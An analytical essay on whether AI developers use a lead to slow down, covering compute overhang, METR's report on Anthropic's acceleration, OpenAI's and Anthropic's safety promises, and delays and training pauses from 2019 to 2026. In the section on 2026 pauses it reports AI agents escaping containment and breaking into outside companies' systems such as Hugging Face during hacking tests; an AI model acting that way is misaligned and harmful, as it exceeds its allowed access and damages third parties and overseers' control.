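OpenAI has defended moving quickly. In February 2023, Altman wrote that developing AGI sooner might lead to a slower take-off because there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly start using.

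Suppose the supply of chips doubles every year whatever AI developers do. If nobody trains a large model for five years, the first developer to try can jump to 32 times the original computing power. If developers use all the available chips from the beginning, they reach the same point in five steps, and society has time to adjust after each one. In that case, starting early makes progress smoother without making the later models more powerful.

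But suppose early success persuades investors to pay for more chip factories and data centres, so that supply quadruples every year instead of doubling. After five years developers have 1,024 times the original computing power. The early start has prevented a possible jump to 32 times the original level, but it has also led to a climb to a level 32 times higher than that jump would have reached.

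Altman's conduct fits the second case better. In February 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand the world's capacity to make chips. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. A company that believed scarce chips were keeping AI development manageable had a reason not to increase the supply. OpenAI could reply that the spending would bring large benefits, or that China would otherwise take the lead, but neither argument shows that the spending would make progress more gradual.

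The overhang argument is partly right. Companies were buying better chips for video games and other uses before ChatGPT, so a long delay would have left some unused computing power. But much of the later supply exists because AI companies ordered it, so without their orders the overhang would have been smaller.

### The 2026 report on Anthropic's speed

The argument also assumes that scarce chips would keep progress slow. The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff, examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024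 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR relied mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. On that index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Without them, an outsider could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and 1.4 when METR included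 models from all developers.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that about 80 percent of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly to assist human researchers. In informal polls, employees said that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence because the employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

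If METR is right, a limited supply of chips is no longer enough to keep progress gradual. That weakens the 2023 argument for starting early, although progress might have been even more abrupt if developers had started later.

Anthropic largely accepted the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that many of them matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement and reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

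Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. He co-authored the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which gave competitors such a roadmap. His present caution is reasonable given how methods spread, but it also protects Anthropic's business and makes METR's conclusions harder to check.

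METR's report measured how fast Anthropic improved its own models. It doesn't show that Anthropic sped up the field, because OpenAI or Google might have made the same gains if Anthropic had never existed. It also doesn't show that Anthropic ignored its chief executive's advice to slow down. Amodei gave that advice in September, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. By then, most of the year that METR measured had already passed.

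### Turning time into risk

The evidence on GPT-3 and ChatGPT suggests that OpenAI brought large language models forward, probably by roughly nine months to a few years. The estimate is nine months if Google and Microsoft would have kept enlarging their models at the same pace without OpenAI, and a few years if their leaders would have stayed as reluctant as they were in 2020. The safety-minded researchers at OpenAI are responsible for only part of that speedup.

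Anthropic probably sped up the field too, but how much is far less certain. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but that gap doesn't show Anthropic's effect, because its rivals may be moving faster in response to it. If competition from Anthropic had made them 10 percent faster for three years, they would have gained between three and four months. Nobody has measured the actual speedup, and it could be close to zero for companies that were already racing each other.

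To work out *a*, a founder who knew exactly how many months she had brought powerful AI forward would still need to know how much risk each month added. The founder in the earlier arithmetic expected her company's extra care to remove 2.5 percentage points of risk. Suppose she brought powerful AI forward by nine months. If each lost month of preparation adds 0.1 points of risk, she adds 0.9 points and still does some good overall. If each adds 0.5 points, she adds 4.5 points and does more harm than good.

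## What developers promised to do with a lead

A developer that has brought powerful AI closer could still make up for it by slowing down at the dangerous stage. Premise 5 of the leading-to-be-safe argument is that it will, and some companies have promised this in writing. The exact wording matters, because a promise can sound firm without requiring the company to do anything.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

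In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

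This promise applies only when OpenAI is behind. OpenAI didn't say in the Charter what it would do if it were ahead. It did write that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone wouldn't be enough.

The trigger is also hard to apply when companies are close together. Suppose OpenAI expects a rival to build AGI in 20 months and expects to take 23 months itself. Both companies then have a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. The clause applies only if the rival would build AGI first, and nobody can forecast AGI to within three months, so OpenAI could honestly believe it was ahead.

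OpenAI nevertheless offered the clause as a reason to trust the company. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) lists the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome.

FeedBagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarizes an essay arguing that Anthropic is the project the Charter describes, because of its safety-focused culture and training methods, and that OpenAI should therefore surrender the race to it. OpenAI has gone on competing. Even if the essay describes Anthropic correctly, its argument also requires showing that Anthropic was likely to build AGI within two years and before OpenAI. That was at least arguable by November 2026, when Amodei said that AI might become able to build its successors without human help "in the near future".

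In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles, and Euronews (2026) reported that they no longer contained the promise to step aside. That month Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody held the ring. This gives OpenAI a reason other than profit for dropping the clause, since helping a rival win would concentrate control of AGI in that rival's hands. But sharing the technology broadly doesn't give anyone more time to make it safe. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June with the clause intact, so it is unclear whether OpenAI considers itself bound by it.

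### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original promise was much closer to what the argument requires. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help somebody build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If its models required safeguards it did not yet have, Anthropic would stop training more capable ones until it had them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, describe this as a commitment to pause development.

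A company could be obliged to make such a pause whether or not it was in the lead. But Anthropic described safeguards in detail only for ASL-2 and ASL-3, which covered the models it expected to build soon. It left ASL-4 and above, which covered the models it most feared, largely undefined until it knew more.

Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (2026) includes some that loosened a requirement the company had just missed or was about to face. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy allowed six months, to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and it put ASL-3 into effect the same month. The changes were small and Anthropic disclosed them, but they show how easily a company can adjust a rule it wrote for itself.

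By early 2026 Anthropic's promise to pause was close to a more serious test. On 10 February the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained the promise.

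### Why Anthropic dropped it

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
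- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. A RAND report had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

The third reason explains less than it seems to, because even if nobody can build the required safeguards, a company can keep a promise not to train models without them by not training the models. Anthropic was unwilling to stop training while others continued.

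Anthropic defended that position in its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The result could be "a world that is less safe". Anthropic admitted that this situation hadn't arisen yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

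Anthropic's executives told journalists that competition was the main reason for dropping its safety pledge. According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given what competitors were doing. Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

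In Gan's model, a lone pause makes the world safer because rivals also slow down, but the companies in the model are all equally careful. A pause would raise the risk only if the company that paused were much more careful than the others, or if its safety research were hard to replace. Anthropic may be right that it meets both conditions, but it gave up a promise meant to restrain it partly because of its own opinion that it is the responsible company.

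### Whether it broke its word

Critics think Anthropic abandoned its promise when keeping it was about to require a sacrifice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Many expect Anthropic to put some effort into safety, but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business plans. They also ask why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

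The timing supports them. Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 requirements alone and at reasonable cost, and it removed the promise before reaching higher levels, whose requirements it might not be able to meet that way.

In Anthropic's defence, it had always called the policy a living document, and it made the change openly. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it says it rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Loose definitions would have been worse, because outsiders would have kept relying on a promise that didn't constrain the company. The episode still bears on whether a developer will use its lead to slow down, because the best-known promise to do so lasted about two and a half years, and the company that made it could cancel it without anyone else's consent.

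Anthropic replaced it with public goals, on which it grades itself. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reported meeting one of these goals almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. That work is useful, but a company can meet such a goal without slowing down.

### Promises that depend on the lead

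Version 3.0 does contain promises to delay, but they all depend on what competitors are doing. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. For now Anthropic's test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. There are three cases:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
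- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor who has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- A competitor has adopted a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

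Anthropic didn't say how many months make a lead significant. If the threshold is six, a company three months ahead doesn't have to delay at all. A company eight months ahead has to delay for at most two months, because by then its lead is down to six. If five companies adopted the same rule, it could require only one of them to delay at a time, and it would require none to delay when the leaders are close together, as Amodei says American companies usually are.

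This promise applies only to a company that has raced far enough ahead and has clear evidence that nobody is close behind. Groves wanted the same kind of proof about the German bomb.

The second promise could keep an industry careful only if it was careful already. If five companies made the promise and all of them could show that their models were safe, each would have to keep up with the others. If none of them could show this, the promise wouldn't require any of them to delay.

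Neither promise covers the situation the argument for leading was meant for, in which a careful company is slightly ahead of a careless one. The first doesn't apply because the lead is too small, and the second doesn't because the rival is too careless. This may soon matter, because METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. The estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic has a highly capable model, since METR compared the pace with that of 2024 and 2025 and looked at only one company's models. But Anthropic has not promised to wait if it crosses its threshold with rivals a few months behind.

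OpenAI's old promise would have made it easier for a leader to slow down, because the company behind would have promised to assist the leader instead of overtaking it. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to delay if it was far ahead, and in April OpenAI omitted its promise to step aside from its new principles.

Anthropic left the promises about competitors in place when it revised the policy in April. It also made clear that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. It used that freedom in November, when it delayed training a model without claiming a significant lead. It therefore did more than its written promise required, but outsiders can't count on it to do so again because the delay was voluntary.

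### When a rival is careless

OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its standards if a competitor's are low. Its Preparedness Framework describes how it tests models for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards they then need. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to do four things:

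1. confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed;
2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
3. judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. One advantage it has over Anthropic's is that a release is public, so outsiders can at least see whether the first condition might apply. But if five companies each relax their safeguards because doing so adds only 0.2 percentage points of risk, which hardly seems meaningful, together they add a full point. And if each needs only to be somewhat safer than the most careless developer, that developer sets the standard for all of them.

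Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, but warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

These clauses rest on the reasonable idea that once everybody has access to one dangerous model, a second may add little danger, and holding it back may achieve little. Joining a rival looked harmless in Grace's games because of the same assumption, which is false if a second release makes an accident more likely or provokes a third.

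Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its model Astra was close to the threshold for critical cyber capabilities. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, so companies would save a good deal of computing by relaxing such requirements. OpenAI still cited the April 2025 version of the framework when it announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra had crossed the threshold.

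### What would make a promise bind

A promise to slow down needs a trigger that people can measure, a judge outside the company, and a cost for breaking it.

Anthropic came closest to a measurable trigger in November 2026, when it promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that the wait doesn't depend on a lead or on what rivals do, and that an evaluator inside the company could check it by counting the days. But in the same essay, Amodei, its CEO, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic committed to only about a fifth of that, presumably because its rivals haven't committed to anything. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he didn't say what evidence would convince it.

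Outsiders still have little power to judge whether a company has kept its word. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately. If they justify going ahead largely by citing the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve. Outside experts must review a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. They can publish their disagreement, but they can't stop the model. In April Anthropic gave the trust power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. The board can still change the policy after consulting the trust.

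To deter a company from breaking a promise, the expected loss must exceed the gain. If racing on is worth $3 billion to a company, and evaluators have a 60 percent chance of catching it, it must lose more than $5 billion if caught. At present a company risks mainly its reputation. Amodei has written that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, so it could lose staff by breaking a promise. But investors don't seem to have minded much. WPXI reported that Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, nine months after it withdrew the promise to pause.

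A binding promise can also do harm if its trigger is badly chosen. A company may stop for a false alarm, or hand its lead to a worse rival and be unable to respond. One solution is a promise that takes effect only once every leading developer has signed it and evaluators can check them all. No developer would then have to slow down alone or need a significant lead first.

A law could do the same without waiting for signatures, and by the end of 2026 both companies wanted common rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and proposed a starting point for shared standards, but also thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". On the same day, Amodei proposed a law that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds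 unless safety and security had improved to match. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to follow roughly that rule on its own.

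## Delays and held-back models from 2019 to 2025

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held back language models that they could probably have released sooner. Until 2026, these delays were the best evidence on premise 5, that a careful developer will use its lead for safety when the time comes. Companies can be slow for many reasons, so a delay shows that a developer spent its lead on caution only if it passes four tests:

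1. The developer was ahead of its rivals.
2. It chose to wait when it could have gone ahead.
3. It used the time for safety work, or to let other people prepare.
4. Waiting cost it money, customers or position.

| Model held back | Length of delay | Ahead? | Own choice? | Time used for safety? | Costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | 9 months | At first | Yes | Yes | Barely |
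| Meena and LaMDA (Google, 2020–23) | About 3 years | Yes, in chatbots | Yes | Unclear | Very |
| Claude (Anthropic, 2022–23) | At least 6 months | Ahead of public products | Mostly | Yes, by its own account | Very |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2022–23) | About 7 months | Yes | Partly | Partly | Little |

In all four cases the company delayed a release, which is easier than delaying research. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and keeps its best model private for six months. If its researchers keep working at full speed, it loses some sales but stays about six months ahead in research. If they stop, its rivals catch up. A late release can prevent misuse and put less pressure on rivals to catch up, but the plans described earlier for using a lead also require the company to stop making its models more capable for a while. Developers paused some training in 2026, but none of these four cases is known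 to have involved such a pause.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others and flood social media with abuse. It released a larger version in May, a still larger one in August and the full model in November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months. Its staff watched online forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing it, but few seemed able to carry it out. Four outside research groups studied GPT-2. One, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version 6.72, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little danger.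 Another group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, but didn't consider the detector accurate enough to use alone.

This was real safety work, but OpenAI had lost its lead before the delay ended. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group that included students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. As the unilateralist's curse predicts, it took only one willing group to make such a model public, even though Leahy had held back.

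OpenAI lost very little by waiting. It had no product to sell, and the delay didn't stop Microsoft from agreeing to invest. Calling a model too dangerous to release also draws attention to it, so OpenAI may have gained from the publicity. It kept enlarging GPT-2 during the delay, as its demonstration for Bill Gates showed.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was more likely because the danger had been small than because OpenAI's caution had worked, since the August version was already public and wrote almost as convincingly as the full one. By then other organizations had released larger models too, and OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule mainly to give future developers a test case.

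It had some value as a rehearsal, and a few other developers staged their own releases. But staging works only if the model stays secret. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own computers before releasing the model itself. Somebody leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Google's chatbots

Google held back its chatbots for much longer. It publicized Meena in early 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, according to 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* (2023). Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pushed the company to release their chatbot, which used more powerful technology than any other available at the time. Management stalled,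 and both men quit. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI business, has called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro.

Google's executives had several reasons to wait:

- **Safety.** They said that Meena didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War* adds that they were sensitive to criticism after firing two prominent researchers in AI ethics.
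- **Reputation.** Jeff Dean told employees in December 2022 that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, as Entrepreneur reported. Gizmodo described the worry as one about users losing trust in Google's other products.
- **Money.** Executives reportedly feared for the company's search advertising business, worth more than $200 billion, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. People who get an answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement.

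Google's next steps help to separate these motives. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 gave Google a much stronger commercial reason to release a chatbot, but didn't make LaMDA any fairer or more accurate. Fortune (2023) reported that Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. Google opened it to a limited number of users in March. It seems more plausible that Google relaxed its standards than that it met them in about three months after failing to for three years. A good deal of its caution therefore probably depended on having no serious competitor.

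Even so, nobody else in the table waited as long as Google, which may well have lost the most by waiting. The delay probably kept powerful chatbots from the public for a year or two. It also let OpenAI release one first, and Google's restraint did not make the race that followed any less intense.

That counts against the argument that a newcomer should enter the field because it will be more careful than the incumbent. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, yet Google turned out to be more cautious about releasing chatbots. An established company has much more to lose than a start-up, including its reputation and a profitable business. But a company that fears embarrassment will mostly guard against offensive or false answers, and it may be no more careful than others about dangers that users never see.

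### Claude in 2022

Anthropic's decision not to release Claude is a much better fit for the argument for leading, because its stated purpose was to avoid starting a race. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for Time, that the company had just finished training the chatbot in the summer of 2022 and that Amodei decided to keep testing it internally. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

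Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic, which then had only about 50 employees, billions of dollars. Amodei told him he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". In a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, he said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, but that "probably the world gained a few months".

Anthropic wrote in *Core views* that it had decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. It wrote in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* that it also gave some outside researchers access before the commercial release. These are the company's own accounts, and its reputation for restraint has helped it recruit. But it published *Core views* in March 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead commercially and holding Claude back looked like an expensive mistake.

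It is less clear whether Anthropic was ahead. Claude was probably better than any chatbot on the market, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, and Amodei himself recalled that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". Anthropic may have had no lead over OpenAI's best unreleased model.

It is also unclear how soon Anthropic could have released Claude. Amodei says Anthropic was free to release its own model once ChatGPT had started the race, yet it took more than three months to do so. Some of that time may have gone to further safety testing. But if a company of 50 people needed three months to turn Claude into a product, a decision in August 2022 to release it would have put it on the market at about the same time as ChatGPT, so the delay had almost no benefit to the world.

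If Anthropic could have released Claude at once and set off the same sort of boom that followed ChatGPT, then holding it back delayed the boom by about three months. However, rumours about Claude may already have hurried OpenAI by a similar amount. So the boom may have come about three months later than if Anthropic had released Claude promptly, but about three months earlier than if nobody had built it.

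Anthropic explained in *Core views* that it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That is a sensible rule for a company that doesn't want to start a race, but it lets the least patient competitor determine when the company stops waiting.

### GPT-4 and the forecasts of acceleration

OpenAI said in its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report it published with the model in March 2023, that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. It had been preparing the release since early August 2022. One of its reasons for taking so long was "acceleration risk", the risk that a race would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner.

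OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at both. But the group tested only versions earlier than the final one, and couldn't train them further for the task.

Much of the same work also made GPT-4 a better product. OpenAI used human feedback to make the model better at following instructions and less likely to invent facts, and people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3.5 about 70 percent of the time. A model straight out of training isn't ready to sell, so OpenAI would have needed some of those months even if it hadn't cared about safety.

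The delay was also less complete than it looked. Nearly four months into it, OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the kind of race it said it was worried about. In February, Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search chatbot, and soon had to restrict it because users reported inaccurate answers. A Wall Street Journal article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google's Cautious Approach to Artificial Intelligence* suggested that Google's slowness might prove prudent.

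OpenAI had also asked forecasters, chosen for their track records in forecasting competitions, how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would each reduce it. The credits of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) list Daniel Kokotajlo as a member of the team that worked on this. He later left OpenAI and became one of its critics.

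OpenAI published the forecast and launched GPT-4 without waiting the extra six months. It didn't say how much acceleration the wait would have prevented, and it called its forecasting method experimental. It also noted that a quiet launch may do little to limit acceleration when a new capability is easy for anyone to try, which it had probably learned from ChatGPT. OpenAI deserves credit for asking the question and publishing an inconvenient answer, but this is a rare case of a developer launching a model despite having a specific forecast of what would slow the race.

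The decision to release GPT-4 in March 2023 looks worse in hindsight. GPT-4 remained at or near the front for about a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3. If OpenAI had waited until September 2023, it would probably still have been first by several months. Its rivals might even have moved more slowly without GPT-4 to study or match. But OpenAI couldn't have known at the time how long its lead would last. A company that is unsure of its lead usually assumes the lead is short, as the American officials in charge of the atomic bomb did in 1944.

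### Promised chips and shorter tests

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, which would have been a bigger sacrifice than releasing a model late. Because the promise covered only computing power secured "so far", the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. If the company's supply tripled in a year, a fifth of the old supply would be about 7 percent of the new one.

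Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Both leaders left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year into the four-year period. Fortune relied largely on unnamed sources. The promise also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have argued that most of the chips weren't due yet. But Leike said publicly as he left that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

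This bears on premise 5 at least as much as the delays do, because keeping the promise would have taken chips away from building better models at OpenAI, and holding back GPT-4 did not.

Developers also became more willing to release models before publishing full safety reports. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its safety report in August. For nearly three months, the public was using the model while outsiders couldn't check the full test results. The *GPT-4o System Card* describes outside testing that began on early versions of the model, so the late report doesn't mean OpenAI skipped testing. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document some weeks later.

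In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, which could explain some of the difference. Automation makes it much faster to run a list of known questions, but finding a danger that nobody thought to look for still takes time. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

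## Pauses and held-back models in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back finished models and also stopped some of their training. Stopping training is the better test of premise 5.

A developer can stop training a model at different stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the developer rewards the model for completing tasks that often involve using tools such as a web browser.

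Several of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents escaped the systems meant to contain them and broke into other organizations' computers, usually during tests of their hacking skills. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists such incidents, all of which became public between July and September, at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

| What the company held back | How long | What continued | What came first |
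|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of its Mythos models | About 4 months, February to June | Use by cyber-defence partners | Its own choice |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks in summer | Smaller training runs and tests | An incident |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests | An incident and worrying test results |
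| Anthropic: some training, outside hacking tests and new product features | Several weeks in summer | Other training and releases | Mostly incidents |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Security testing | An incident |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended, from 28 September | Training, from 1 October | Its researchers' concerns |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks, from November | Other research | Its own choice |
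| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Open-ended, announced 30 November | Other research | Its own choice |

### Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic first had its Mythos models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). It feared what hackers would do with them, so in the meantime it let only a small group of partners use them for cyber defence. In May its president, Daniela Amodei, told Stanford students that a release would be irresponsible until "all of the patching that needs to be done is done" (The Stanford Daily, *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*, 2026).

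This delay does better on the four tests than any earlier one. Anthropic made the decision itself, defenders got time to repair their software, and customers went without a product they wanted. Anthropic also seems to have been ahead of its competitors. Dario Amodei says that it "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, a rival reached roughly that level no more than about eight months after Anthropic did, and Anthropic had kept its own models from general use for roughly half of that time.

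But Anthropic gave up more of a lead in the market than in research. METR estimates that in the year that includes those four months, Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast as before. A company with sole use of the best AI research assistant might even pull further ahead of its rivals while its customers wait.

Daniela Amodei also told the students that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", though she admitted that it is uncomfortable to tell customers they can't have the technology yet. If she is right that safety is good for business, the sacrifice was smaller than it looked.

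The suspension of Fable 5, another of Anthropic's advanced models, is much weaker evidence of restraint, because the American government may have caused it. *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of an article from The Information published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, mentions restrictions that the US Commerce Department had placed on Anthropic's most advanced models. Some investors counted these among the major threats to the company and complained that Amodei wouldn't take advice about them. Investors don't usually talk about a company's own precautions that way. If the restrictions caused the suspension, Anthropic lost sales because a government made it stop, and that doesn't show what the company would do with a lead if left alone.

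### OpenAI's pauses

In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services that Fortune (2026) doesn't name. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research clusters. It soon allowed code to run again in a more secure way, then decided case by case what else could resume.

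On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check that its safeguards worked and that the models behaved well. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

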